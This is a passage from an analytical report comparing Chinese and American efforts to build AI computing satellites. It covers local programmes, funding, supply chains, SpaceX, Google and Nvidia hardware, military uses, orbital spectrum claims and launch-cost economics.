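The city of Beijing's main coordinating body for space computing, the Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center, is newer than the ministry's committee. The city set it up on 1 June 2026, according to CCPIT's *Chinese cities make forays into space computing* (2026), and formally opened it four weeks later in Haidian, the university district in the north-west. The city's economy and information technology bureau approved the center. The company Beijing Tiansuan Xinglian Technology runs it with an alliance of universities, research institutes, state-owned enterprises and private companies.

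The center has six work areas, which the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026) and other accounts describe in slightly different words:

1. chips designed for use in space
2. high-performance computers for satellites to carry
3. the satellites themselves
4. AI models that run in orbit
5. a cloud network that connects satellites with the ground and controls them
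6. services that sell computing in orbit, including by the token

The center also plans test facilities that outside companies can use, for anything from a single chip to a complete system. These may be its most useful contribution, because testing whether a chip will survive in orbit requires vacuum chambers and particle beams that few small firms can afford.

The alliance has 108 founding members, but Zhang and Li describe them as "initial prospective participants", which suggests that joining commits a member to very little. Tom's Hardware's *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* makes the alliance sound more binding than that. The state-owned operator China Mobile, which was at the opening, already had its own plans to write common standards for satellites and ground equipment as part of 6G, and then build a central "computing brain" to assign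 work to both.

The center is one of several space computing efforts in Beijing. A different city agency, the science and technology commission, helped announce Orbital Chenguang's gigawatt data centers. In the week the city set up the center, Jiang (2026) reported in *China launches space computing hub as SpaceX gears up for historic IPO* that a separate space computing institute had launched in Beijing.

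In September, development zones in Beijing, Tianjin and the neighbouring province of Hebei began an initiative to build a "space computing power corridor". It aims to create a single computing network across the region, according to Yicai Global's *Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei to Co-Build Space Computing Power Industry Ecosystem*. This is better evidence of coordination than the alliance, because the zones are public bodies that can offer land and tax breaks. So far it is only an initiative, and Tianjin also has its own space computing center or institute.

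### Chengdu, Shanghai and Zhejiang

Chengdu promotes itself by pointing to its existing factories. Xinhua reports that the surrounding province of Sichuan supplies about 30 percent of China's satellite payloads, the equipment a satellite carries to do its job. Sichuan's companies can develop and make products in more than 80 percent of the aerospace industry's segments. Chengdu's vice mayor, Xu Xingguo, calls the city western China's only hub with a complete industry chain for satellites and rockets.

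Those figures cover the whole aerospace industry, which was worth about 50 billion yuan in Sichuan in 2025. ADA Space's total revenue that year was equal to 1.4 percent of that amount, and only part of the revenue came from satellites. The city's 145 "pilot and concept-verification platforms" serve many technologies besides space. The clearest sign of financial support is that a state-owned Chengdu fund holds shares in ADA Space.

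Shanghai bases its claim on engineering talent and a shortage of clean power. Li Ye, the industry association head, told Zhang that the city has little renewable energy for its data centers and is home to one of China's two main spacecraft design centers. The energy argument is weak, because Shanghai companies can already send computing work to data centers in western China, where land and renewable power are plentiful, and a fibre-optic cable to Gansu costs much less than a rocket.

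Reports on Shanghai's plans also tend to present them as further along than they are. The full headline of *China's space-computing race moves beyond single satellites* (Yu, 2026) includes the claim that the city's gigawatt-scale ambition "lands in orbit". But the article appeared on 15 September, two days after the Pearl constellation's partners started the project and a month before its pilot satellite launched.

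Zhejiang has put the most computing satellites into orbit through a public institution, Zhejiang Lab, but the lab's targets have been unreliable. Its director, Wang Jian, told the Global Times that the lab and its partner companies would deploy more than 50 computing satellites in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, they have added two.

### The money behind the targets

The table lists what each public backer has announced and how much money it is known to have provided. A dash means no figure is known.

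| Backer | Announced | Money provided |
|---|---|---|
| CASC | About 1 gigawatt by 2030 | – |
| Industry ministry | Support for research; an industry committee | – |
| Beijing | An innovation center; gigawatt data centers by 2035 | Beijing funds bought Orbital Chenguang shares in May 2026, for an estimated 30 million yuan |
| Chengdu and Sichuan | A space computing hub | A state fund's stake in ADA Space, amount unknown |
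| Shanghai | Two large networks, led by local companies | – |
| Zhejiang | About 1,000 satellites by 2032 | Support for Zhejiang Lab, amount unknown |

Most of the traceable money came from investors buying shares. ADA Space's 2026 fundraising and Orbital Chenguang's share sales together brought in about 4.5 billion yuan, some of it from state-owned funds. Orbital Chenguang also has bank credit lines worth almost thirteen times that amount, but it has not announced any loans.

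Public bodies also support the industry as customers, although they pay slowly. State-owned customers and the projects they lead account for most of the money ADA Space is owed. Until they pay, the company relies on its shareholders and banks to cover the gap.

Zhang sees who will pay as the biggest question facing space computing. The existing market is small. 杨 cites an estimate that customers worldwide spent $5.25 billion on satellite data services in 2024 and will spend $12.3 billion in 2032. The 2024 figure covers all kinds of satellite data and is still well below Orbital Chenguang's $8.4 billion in credit lines. In-orbit processing could win some of that spending by delivering results faster, but a network of gigawatt data centers would need customers from the much larger market for ordinary computing.

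### The supply chain

Building a computing satellite takes a chipmaker, a server designer, a satellite factory, a laser supplier and a rocket company. A cloud company may then sell the computing time. DIGITIMES's *China’s space-computing push draws chipmakers, satellite firms, and rocket companies* (2026) describes businesses from across this chain entering the field, and China now has at least one active company at every step:

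| Step | Companies involved |
|---|---|
| Chips | MetaX, Biren |
| Servers and satellite computers | Sugon, Dongfang Tiansuan |
| Satellites | ADA Space, GalaxySpace, STAR.VISION |
| Laser links | Laser Starcom, Lanta Intelligence |
| Rockets | CASC, LandSpace, CAS Space |
| Cloud services and networks | Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, China Mobile |

Some of these companies are only trying to secure an early position in case the market grows. In July 2025 the server maker Sugon signed a framework agreement on space computing with Geovis, a satellite-data company. Both companies grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geovis's president, Shao Zongyou, said they would discuss building a constellation, partly to secure a strategic position in the future space industry. Sugon's president, Li Jun, imagined people using their phones to open files stored in orbit. Framework agreements usually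 leave prices and quantities for later contracts, so this one is evidence of interest more than demand.

*Seizing strategic high ground of space computing power*, the article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, identifies problems at almost every stage of space computing, including high launch costs, limited chip performance, and difficulties with satellite manufacturing and communication between satellites. It also finds that ground facilities and applications do not yet bring in enough business to sustain themselves.

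At Xu Guoguang's figure of 40,000 yuan per kilogram, a 400-kilogram satellite costs 16 million yuan to launch, more than half the average price in ADA Space's order book. SpaceX lowered its costs by flying the same boosters many times. In March 2026, Caixin Global's *China Satellite Investment Soars as SpaceX Sparks Race* reported that most Chinese rockets were single-use and more expensive, and that the first successful tests of reusable ones might come by 2027.

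American export controls hurt Chinese computing projects more in orbit than on the ground, because weaker chips are harder to make up for in orbit. A data center on the ground can use more chips and buy more electricity, but a satellite that needs twice the power for the same work must also carry twice the solar panel and radiator. At Chenguang-1's weight of 67 kilograms per kilowatt, each extra kilowatt adds about 2.7 million yuan to the launch cost. If inefficient chips made a 10-kilowatt computer need 20 kilowatts, launching it would cost about 27 million yuan more, nearly as much as one of ADA Space's satellites costs.

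Satellite manufacturing looks easier to fix. GalaxySpace's chief scientist, Zhang Shijie, told Zhang and Li that the company's factory already uses assembly robots and automated testing. Zhang Shijie sees lower satellite costs and mass production as the key to a network that can grow. Orders are a more serious constraint, because an automated factory makes satellites cheaply only when it is busy.

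Communication between satellites and the ground is improving too. Engineers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences doubled the speed of AIRSAT-02's laser link to the ground, from 60 to 120 gigabits per second, by changing only its software. *中国正在把一座“数据中心”拆开送上太空* (反熵, 2026) reports that the satellite then sent down 12.656 terabits (about 1.6 terabytes) in one continuous transmission, which takes a little under two minutes at full speed. A remote-sensing satellite that collects 0.1 petabyte a day would need about 63 such transmissions to send a day's data. Links between satellites, the weakness that the bulletin article names, are further behind, as the Three-Body team's half-connected network showed in February.

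反熵 also identifies software as a problem. Companies traditionally write a satellite's software for its specific hardware and fix its tasks before launch. If that continued, every new satellite would add its own programs to maintain, and management costs would rise as the network grew. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications has made progress with programs that operators can replace in orbit. Common software would save money only if the networks agreed to use it, but Zhejiang Lab has built a separate system to manage its satellites, and China Mobile plans another.

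### National programme or competing projects

TechRepublic writes that Orbital Chenguang feels like part of "a coordinated national effort". A good deal of evidence supports this view. CASC timed its goal to the national five-year plan, the ministry created a committee for the industry, and a state institute tests the satellites. *The Final Frontier* (2025), a chapter by the USCC, an advisory commission of the US Congress, describes a "whole-of-government strategy", with civil, military and commercial parts, to make China the world's leading space power.

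The commission is writing about space as a whole, though, and a national space strategy does not require a single plan for computing in orbit. 反熵 is more specific, describing China as sending up a data center in pieces, with one institution testing computers, another software and another fast links. But the satellites would look the same whether the institutions were dividing up one project or each pursuing its own. The pieces will form a data center only if somebody designs them to fit together, and 反熵 acknowledges that no complete orbital data center exists yet.

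The projects also differ in purpose. Ling contrasts SpaceX, which sees orbit as a way around Earth's limits, with a Chinese approach of processing data where satellites collect it. That approach fits the Three-Body constellation and the bulletin article's view of where the value lies. It does not fit Orbital Chenguang, which wants to serve users on the ground, or Xinhua's account of Chengdu, which cites the shortage of land and energy for ground data centers. A central planner would probably have settled the purpose first, because image analysis needs many modest satellites near the cameras, while a data center for Earth needs enormous solar panels and radiators.

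The planned networks also overlap. The plans for ADA Space, Zhejiang Lab, Chaozhisuan, Xingshu, STAR.VISION and the Tiansuan constellation total about 7,100 satellites, and at least four of the six are meant to sell or share computing time with outside users. Chengdu and Shanghai each advertise a complete local industry. Chinese local governments have often backed their own companies in new technologies in the same way, from solar panels to electric cars. This leads to duplication and failures, but it can also produce strong companies that sell at low prices.

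Chinese experts find coordination lacking. *新形势下我国商业航天高质量发展研究*, a study by 王海南, 周志成, 高志华 and colleagues in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, lists poor coordination and slow progress on core technology among the problems of China's commercial space industry. The bulletin article says that a "new national system", in which the state directs resources towards a strategic technology, is driving China's efforts. It also urges the government to use that system to coordinate state and commercial projects, which suggests that the system does not yet do so effectively.

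Competition fits the evidence better at present. Central agencies encourage the field, test its satellites and control approvals, while cities, institutes and companies choose the projects and raise most of the money that can be traced. National priorities still help these companies raise money, because a bank or city fund takes less political risk when it backs a technology that a ministry has endorsed, even if the business is unproven. Some founders may use the slogan cynically to raise money, but some companies have also put satellites in orbit.

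Space computing could develop the way satellite internet has in China. Caixin Global reports that satellite internet's commercial prospects there are uncertain because the 5G network on the ground is so good, but that the government supports it for strategic independence. MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics* also finds that much of this effort comes from fear of relying on infrastructure that other countries control. In 2021 the central government created a single state company, China SatNet, to build a national network, and it absorbed the plans of two state contractors. Even then, Shanghai had enough money to keep backing a rival, Qianfan, which now aims for 15,000 satellites.

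## The American projects and the rivalry with China

American companies have put only a few AI computers in orbit, far fewer than China has. Google and a startup called Starcloud have each flown data-center chips on a small test satellite. SpaceX has permission for up to a million computing satellites, about 360 times as many as ADA Space plans, but has launched none of them yet. It launches more rockets than all of China's rocket makers together.

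### SpaceX's permission for a million satellites

In early 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for approval of the network now called Starmind. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to deny the application. SpaceX answered them in March with its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), and the FCC approved the application on 25 November. The network would fill six layers of orbits at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometres, according to Canales's *Starmind* (2026).

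According to the FCC's (2026) notice of the application, the computing satellites would send data by laser to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, which would pass it to the ground. The satellites would therefore not have to wait to pass over a ground station. Starlink has thousands of satellites in service, so SpaceX already has the kind of relay network that ADA Space and Orbital Chenguang still need.

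The FCC requires SpaceX to have only one satellite in orbit by November 2033 and did not require a bond, which an operator loses if it never launches. According to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026), all million must be in orbit by 2040. The FCC has traditionally cut a late operator's licence down to the satellites it has launched, so if SpaceX missed that date, it would probably lose only its permission to launch the rest.

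SpaceX will need further approval before it can build most of its network, because the FCC accepted its debris plan only for altitudes below 600 kilometres and SpaceX wants to put nearly all the satellites higher than that. A dead satellite at 500 kilometres falls back to Earth within years, but one at 1,000 kilometres can stay up for centuries.

Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales once worked for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed the application, but the launch figures also give reason to doubt a larger fleet. SpaceX has told investors that its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year would take thousands of launches annually. It has clearance for about 145 launches a year of Starship, its largest rocket, which has reached orbit twice.

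If each Starship carried 100 tonnes and the satellites weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, about a seventh of the figure for Orbital Chenguang's test satellite, 145 launches a year would deliver about 1.45 gigawatts. That is a tiny part of SpaceX's goal, but more than the one gigawatt that China's state-owned CASC wants by 2030.

### The AI1 satellite and Nvidia's computer for orbit

SpaceX plans to launch its first Starmind satellite, AI1, in 2027 carrying Nvidia chips, according to 快科技's *4枚TPU芯片上天！谷歌太空AI首秀* (2026). The network's satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across, Szondy (2026) writes in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. That is about the length of a Boeing 747.

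On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer it is designing with SpaceX for AI computing satellites. It is a space version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's newest AI chips. It is a third of the size and weight of the rack on the ground, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

Nvidia rates the ground version at about 1,260 PFLOPS with eight-bit numbers. If the space version matches it, one Kyber Galaxy will be about 40 times as fast as ADA Space's Libra 32P and more than 15 times as fast as all the computers known to be in orbit on Chinese and American computing satellites combined.

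Power and cooling will be harder to provide than speed. A ground rack of this kind draws roughly 200 kilowatts. By Turyshev's figures, a satellite would need about 1,100 square metres of solar panels to supply that much power, around two fifths of the area on the International Space Station. It would also need at least 240 square metres of radiator at room temperature. On a satellite 70 metres across, the panels would have to be about 16 metres deep on average. Such panels are conceivable, but no mass-produced satellite has unfolded anything like them. It is unclear whether AI1 will carry a complete Kyber Galaxy or a smaller computer.

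NVIDIA also wants other companies to build satellites around the design (NVIDIA, 2026). American startups could then buy a finished computer and focus on the spacecraft. ADA Space can't do this because of export controls.

### Google's prototype and the 15-minute limit

Google's Project Suncatcher is the research effort behind the proposal, described earlier, for a tight cluster of 81 satellites. Its prototype satellite launched on 1 October 2026, as Beals (2026) announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. It shared a SpaceX Falcon 9 with other customers' satellites. In May, Nikkei Asia's *The AI space race* still gave 2027 as the expected launch year.

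The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google built it with Planet Labs, a company that photographs the Earth. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the mission will show how well the chips withstand the vibration of launch, then radiation and extreme temperatures. On 30 October, Google announced the first AI response from one of the chips in orbit in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026). Google had planned to run Gemma, one of its models with freely available parameters, so the response probably came from that model.

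Chinese reports often mention that the satellite can compute for only about 15 minutes at a time, and ADA Space used the same number to support its claim to a world record. *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs* (Haslam, 2026) had already given the number on 25 September, six days before the launch, and attributed the limit to overheating. 快科技 repeated it on 13 October with the word "reportedly" and no source.

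The 15-minute figure therefore began as a limit expected before launch, not a measurement from orbit. It most likely came from Google's engineers, who knew how the satellite would shed its heat. ADA Space compared the time its own satellite had spent training with the time Google's was designed to spend on any kind of computing, and Google has not announced any training.

A small radiator normally imposes a limit of this kind. Haslam puts the satellite's solar power at 1,000 watts. If the chips used all of it for 15 minutes, they would release 0.9 megajoules, enough to warm 50 kilograms of aluminium by 20 degrees. The satellite can absorb that heat in its structure and radiate it away during a pause. Large radiators would have allowed longer runs, but Google does not need them to test whether its chips survive in orbit.

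The prototype is therefore a poor guide to how well Google could cool a real data center, and it cannot test the laser links that the planned cluster depends on. Google intends to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test those links.

### Starcloud and other American hardware in orbit

Starcloud, a startup backed by Nvidia, launched an H100 in November 2025 and says it then trained the first large language model in space. It used NanoGPT, a popular teaching tool, to train the model on the works of Shakespeare. Models trained this way usually have about 10 million to 124 million parameters. If the Libra did train all of Qwen3-32B, it trained a model at least 250 times as large as these.

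The length of Starcloud's run is unknown. On the ground, NanoGPT's standard Shakespeare exercise takes about three minutes on a chip older than the H100, so the run may have been very short. Even so, it showed, almost a year before ADA Space's launch, that an ordinary data-center chip could train a model in orbit. The satellite may no longer be in orbit, because it flew very low, where air drag brings small satellites down fairly quickly.

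Other American computers in orbit fly on spacecraft built mainly for something else. Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent its first commercial server to the International Space Station in 2017. Axiom Space put two small computing nodes into orbit in January 2026, aboard communications satellites owned by the Canadian company Kepler. Some of Planet's imaging satellites carry small Nvidia processors to analyse the images they take.

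Cowboy Space, a company in California and Washington state, plans to fly a cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips in April 2027. The company will use it to process weather data under an agreement with NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, and to do a job for an AI company it has not named. In a ground test that simulated space, Cowboy Space cut a weather-data task from 12 hours to 35 seconds, according to China Daily's *AI heads to space as orbital computing gathers momentum* (2026). The gain came from faster computing, which is also available on the ground.

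Ali Javaheri, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Nikkei Asia that some startups' talk of replacing ground data centers seems almost like a marketing ploy. Running a language model on a Mac Mini, Javaheri said, does not make someone's desk a data center. The same criticism applies to every Chinese computing satellite now in orbit.

### Who leads on what

The table compares the two countries as of early December 2026. It covers satellites whose main purpose includes AI computing and leaves out ordinary imaging satellites with a small AI processor.

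| Measure | China | United States | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing satellites in orbit | About 33 to 41 | A few, including guest computers | China |
| Known nominal speed at eight bits | About 46 to 62 POPS | About 9 to 11 POPS | China |
| Longest training run with a known length | 45 minutes 33 seconds | – | China, by default |
| Money raised or promised | About 4.5 billion yuan from share sales by two companies, plus 57.7 billion in credit lines | No separate figure for SpaceX or Google | Not comparable |
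| Rocket launches to orbit in 2025 | About 90 | About 165 by SpaceX's Falcon rockets alone | United States |

China clearly leads in satellites, though the exact number is uncertain. The range reflects conflicting counts for the Tiansuan constellation and includes the twelve satellites that ADA Space shares with Zhejiang Lab only once.

With the following adjustments and assumptions, China has roughly five to seven times as much computing power in orbit as the United States. The Chinese total combines Star-Compute's 50 POPS with about 12 from Orbital Chenguang's Chenguang-1, which is half that satellite's four-bit figure. The lower end of the range allows for the possibility that ADA Space's 32 PFLOPS depends on skipping half of the multiplications, as Nvidia's similar figure does. The American total consists of one H100 and Google's four chips, assuming they are the Trillium model that Google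 tested in a proton beam.

One launch could end that lead. All the Chinese satellites in the total have, combined, at most about a twentieth of the nominal speed of one Vera Rubin rack on the ground, so a single working Kyber Galaxy would put the United States far ahead.

Funding is the hardest thing to compare. SpaceX and Google pay for their projects out of much larger company budgets, while most of the Chinese total is credit that Orbital Chenguang may never use. The company's 57.7 billion yuan in credit is nearly three times the 21 billion yuan that MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, gives for all investment in the country's commercial space sector in 2024. Direct support from Beijing looks small by comparison. Nikkei Asia reports that the industry ministry offers awards of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for each research project on space computing.

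State money is nevertheless common in Chinese space companies. MERICS examined 100 of them and found that about 48 percent of their funding rounds included direct government sources. Only 24 percent of the companies had disclosed no state-linked funding. American projects rely more on large companies' profits and private investors, although SpaceX also earns a great deal from government contracts.

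The American lead in launches is the most important difference for the future. China launched about 180 satellites for its two largest internet networks in 2025, by MERICS's count. SpaceX launched about 3,000 Starlink satellites that year, most of them heavier than ADA Space's. At that pace, it could launch all of Star-Compute in under a year.

Other American companies cannot count on that capacity. Google and Starcloud bought their launches from SpaceX, which will soon compete with them. Jacob Flores of Type One Ventures, an investment firm, told Nikkei Asia that SpaceX would put its own computing satellites first. A startup may then have to pay more, wait longer or find another rocket company. ADA Space also depends on other companies for launches, but no Chinese rocket company yet launches as often as SpaceX and has its own computing network.

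The two countries' industries still do business with each other. CGTN (2026) reported that a SpaceX team visited Chinese solar panel makers, including JinkoSolar, in February 2026. The team looked at firms working on perovskite cells, which are lighter and more flexible than ordinary solar cells. SpaceX would need a very large number of solar cells for Starmind, and China dominates their production.

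### Power for Earth or data from space

Chinese researchers and investors often say that the two countries want computing satellites for different reasons. Hong Shangguan, a venture investor who used to work for a Lenovo-backed firm, told Nikkei Asia that American companies want to send data to orbit for processing because they lack electricity on the ground. China has plenty of electricity, Shangguan said, so its priority is to process data that satellites have collected and cannot easily send down. Ling draws the same contrast between SpaceX and China's Xingshu network.

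The figures Nikkei Asia quotes seem to support this. The International Data Center Authority, a Washington think tank, puts American data centers at 29.2 gigawatts, or 6 percent of the country's grid, and Chinese ones at 8.5 gigawatts, or 0.8 percent. But the Chinese figure looks too low. Data centers drawing 8.5 gigawatts all year would use about 74 billion kilowatt-hours, while China officially projects that demand from computing will grow by more than 100 billion kilowatt-hours each year. The think tank may be counting only some kinds of data center. The basic point still holds, because China's grid is much larger and expands faster.

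American companies also face opposition from people who live near proposed data centers. Orbital data centers would avoid this opposition, but companies would face objections from astronomers and other satellite operators, as the petitions against Starmind showed.

The contrast works well for research satellites such as Zhejiang Lab's, but not for the largest Chinese plans. ADA Space wants to serve vehicles, drones and robots, and Orbital Chenguang wants to serve users of ordinary data centers. Both would send data up, process it in orbit and send the results back, as SpaceX intends to. Even Xingshu, Ling's example of the Chinese approach, would rent computers by the hour to banks and shipping companies.

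American projects also span both uses of orbital computing. NVIDIA promotes Kyber Galaxy for moving AI work off Earth and for analysing satellite images in orbit, near the cameras that take them. Cowboy Space's first customer is a weather agency, and Google's partner in Suncatcher owns one of the world's largest fleets of imaging satellites.

The American and Chinese projects therefore differ mostly in emphasis and timing. China's working satellites do more analysis of data from space, while the long-term plans in both countries depend on customers on Earth. A shortage of power explains SpaceX's plans better than Orbital Chenguang's. Hong suggested that Chinese companies are pursuing the technology, though it is immature and expensive, because China has to secure a position now. If that is the real reason, cheap electricity on the ground will not discourage them.

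### Military uses

Fast analysis in orbit is more valuable for finding moving targets than for most civilian work. A warship at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometres in an hour. If three hours pass between a photograph and a warning, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 87,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Austria. With a five-minute delay, the circle is only 67 square kilometres, and an aircraft or missile with its own sensor could search it easily.

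The satellite would detect a ship the same way it would detect a forest fire, then send the ship's position to a commander through a relay satellite. A program that finds cargo ships for a port authority can find naval vessels after some retraining, so it is hard to tell civilian and military satellites apart by their equipment.

Armed forces already have faster ways to get data to the ground than most companies do, including relay satellites and stations around the world, so they would save less than three hours. They would also run a greater risk if the satellite sent down only a position and discarded the image, because nobody could check whether the model had misidentified a ferry as a destroyer.

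Deepak Sachdeva, whom the organisers of a September conference identified as the US Air Force's chief information officer, told China Daily that orbital computing could not yet handle large amounts of data in near real time. Sachdeva expected that to change in 12 to 18 months and recommended starting with trials on reconnaissance. Sachdeva also said that deployment might be faster in China because American projects take longer to complete.

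The evidence that China's computing satellites serve its military is much weaker than some American statements imply. NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, says that China is developing the Three-Body constellation "to integrate orbital computing into a broader military and intelligence strategy". The summary of its study states this as fact without citing any evidence. The summary also claims that about 95 percent of solar energy is lost before it reaches Earth, although more than two thirds gets through the atmosphere at noon on a clear day.

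Zhejiang Lab's published tests are all civilian, so the claim of military use rests on what the satellites could do and on how closely China's civilian and military institutions work together. The published record does not rule out military use, since armed forces rarely announce what they use.

MERICS has firmer evidence, but it concerns satellite internet. It finds that Starlink's role in Ukraine surprised the Chinese military and made it more eager for its own network. Chinese military analysts see Guowang, the network run by the state company China SatNet, as an answer to American activity in low orbit, and expect it to help drones and mobile units communicate. MERICS also describes wider plans that include AI-equipped satellites and laser links, so the military is probably interested in computing satellites. But the study does not show that the military uses the satellites of ADA Space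 or Zhejiang Lab.

War also gives both countries a reason to want backup computers in orbit. Nikkei Asia reports that the Iran war put three Amazon data centers in the Middle East out of action. A missile aimed at a city cannot reach a satellite, and losing one satellite would not disable a network of thousands. But MERICS also finds that Chinese military researchers are studying how to disable an opponent's satellites, with weapons or by disrupting the supply of parts. A large network of small satellites would survive such an attack better than Orbital Chenguang's few enormous structures.

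### Claims to frequencies and orbits

Radio signals from one satellite network can interfere with another's, so countries file their plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). An operator that files later normally has to avoid interfering with one that filed earlier, which gives every country a reason to file early and for more satellites than it is sure to build. According to CGTN, China submitted plans for about 200,000 satellites in January 2026. CGTN mentions the Chinese plans alongside SpaceX's plans for a million satellites, but does not link the Chinese plans to computing.

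The ITU sets deadlines to prevent operators from holding frequencies they do not use. An operator has seven years to put its first satellite into service. Counting from the end of that period, it needs 10 percent of the network in orbit within two years, half within five and all within seven. SpaceX's deadlines of 2033 and 2040 fit this schedule. If China filed in January 2026 for 200,000 satellites, it would need about 20,000 in orbit by early 2035. It had just over 1,100 satellites of all kinds in August 2025, according to MERICS.

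China's internet networks show how difficult these deadlines can be. Guowang and the Shanghai-backed Qianfan together plan about 28,000 satellites, and each needed 10 percent of its total in orbit by the end of 2026. When MERICS made its count, they had launched only about 260, which left more than 2,600 to launch in a year, a pace MERICS calls impossible. An operator that misses the first deadline keeps a claim to only ten times the number of satellites it has in orbit.

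ADA Space's claim is easier to defend because it is smaller. The company has ITU approval for 3,157 satellites, so the 10 percent mark would be about 316. That is still more than twice as many as it expects to have built for the programme by the end of 2028.

Radio frequencies may matter less to computing networks than to internet networks. An internet satellite needs radio to reach millions of small antennas, while a computing satellite can send most of its data by laser through a relay. The ITU does not regulate laser frequencies, and narrow beams rarely interfere with each other. The computing satellite still needs some radio spectrum for commands and emergencies, and the relay needs much more.

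Physical space in orbit is likely to cause more trouble. An ITU filing for low orbit protects a network's radio signals but does not reserve a stretch of orbit for its satellites. SpaceX, Google, ADA Space and Orbital Chenguang all want dawn-dusk orbits or others with long hours of sunlight. SpaceX's layers cover all the altitudes from 700 to 800 kilometres, the range Orbital Chenguang has chosen for structures several kilometres across.

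Neighbouring operators in that region would have to share accurate positions and agree on which satellite should move when two come too close. China has already accused Starlink of increasing the risk of collisions, and no international body has the power to decide which satellite must move.

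## Whether computing in orbit can compete with the ground

The economic case for orbital data centers assumes that sunlight in orbit is free and nearly constant, that land and grid connections on the ground are scarce, that launch prices will fall a long way, and that satellites will last long enough to earn back their cost. The first two assumptions are largely true, but an operator saves less from them than it might seem. The case therefore depends mostly on launch prices, satellite lifespan, and how much a satellite weighs for each kilowatt it supplies.

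### Free sunlight and scarce grid connections

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a ground data center. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt center costs $35–60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of energy a year. Over five years, free sunlight would save about $3 billion, or 5 to 9 percent of the construction cost, but the operator would have to buy and launch the solar panels.

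Supporters can reply that orbit also removes the need for substations, cooling plant, land and buildings. In van Berkel's breakdown these cost roughly $26–40 billion, far more than the electricity. Since the chips cost about the same in either place, the fairest test is whether satellites and their launches would cost less than these facilities and the electricity combined.

Grid connections are a problem for data centers in the United States. These data centers used 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023 and may use 325 to 580 billion in 2028. Turyshev calculates that the increase would add 17 to 46 gigawatts of average demand, and finds that connections, transmission lines and equipment deliveries often limit this growth more than the energy supply does.

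But operators who move to orbit to avoid waiting for power would have to wait for rockets instead. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a typical figure in Turyshev's study, 17 gigawatts of satellites would weigh 680,000 tonnes. Launching them over five years would take about 1,360 Starship flights a year at 100 tonnes each, more than nine times as many as SpaceX is cleared to fly.

Computing in orbit could still help a company that cannot get power in time, but there are quicker options on the ground. In a cost comparison published by NSDPI, the ground data center runs on leased gas turbines, so it would not have to wait for a grid connection. Elon Musk has said SpaceX will build 10 gigawatts of data centers on the ground by the end of 2027, according to 虎嗅网's *朱雀三号稳稳回收，蓝箭航天IPO会“炸”吗* (2026).

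### The launch price at which orbit breaks even

A simple formula gives the cost of launching enough satellite to supply one kilowatt for one year:

launch cost per kilowatt-year = price per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt ÷ years of service

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google apply this to a Starlink v2 mini satellite, which they estimate weighs 575 kilograms, generates 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. That is about 20.5 kilograms per kilowatt. At the Falcon 9 price they use, $3,600 per kilogram, launching it costs about $14,700 per kilowatt-year. An American data center pays $570 to $3,000 for the same amount of electricity, including power for cooling.

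The two costs are equal at a launch price of about $140 per kilogram where electricity is cheapest, and $730 where it is most expensive. The table applies the same calculation to other prices, at 6.9 yuan to the dollar. The range for China comes from 钛媒体's *蓝箭航天再闯IPO，2029年追上马斯克？*, and the rocket designer Xu Guoguang gave the 40,000-yuan figure for mainstream Chinese rockets.

| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt-year |
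|---|---|
| China, general range: 50,000–100,000 yuan ($7,200–14,500) | $30,000–60,000 |
| China, Xu's figure: 40,000 yuan ($5,800) | $24,000 |
| Falcon 9: $3,600 | $14,700 |
| Zhuque-3, long-term target: 20,000 yuan ($2,900) | $12,000 |
| Starship, possible price in the mid-2030s: $200 | $810 |

Launching on a Falcon 9 costs 5 to 26 times too much for computing in orbit to break even, and Chinese launches cost about 8 to 100 times too much. Even the long-term target price for LandSpace's reusable Zhuque-3 rocket is four times the most favourable break-even price.

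The result also depends heavily on the weight of the satellite. Starlink satellites are light for their power because they do not carry a large computer or the radiators it would need. A heavier satellite needs a cheaper launch:

| Kilograms per kilowatt | Break-even launch price per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 10 (Musk's target) | $285–1,500 |
| 20.5 (Starlink v2 mini) | $140–730 |
| 40 (Turyshev's typical case) | $70–375 |
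| 67 (Chenguang-1) | $45–225 |

These break-even prices are too favorable to orbit because they leave out the cost of building the satellite. Turyshev includes it and compares the total with the cost of a ground center's buildings, power equipment and cooling, which is $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that cost with a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the operator can spend $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching it. Falcon 9's list price for launch alone is $3,360 per kilogram. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links or operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

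Building the satellites may be a bigger obstacle than launching them. In NSDPI's comparison, which uses a model by Andrew McCalip, a one-gigawatt center would cost $16.6 billion on the ground and $135.6 billion in orbit over five years, excluding the chips. The orbital figure assumes launches at $1,600 per kilogram, and it would still be $58.9 billion at $1 per kilogram.

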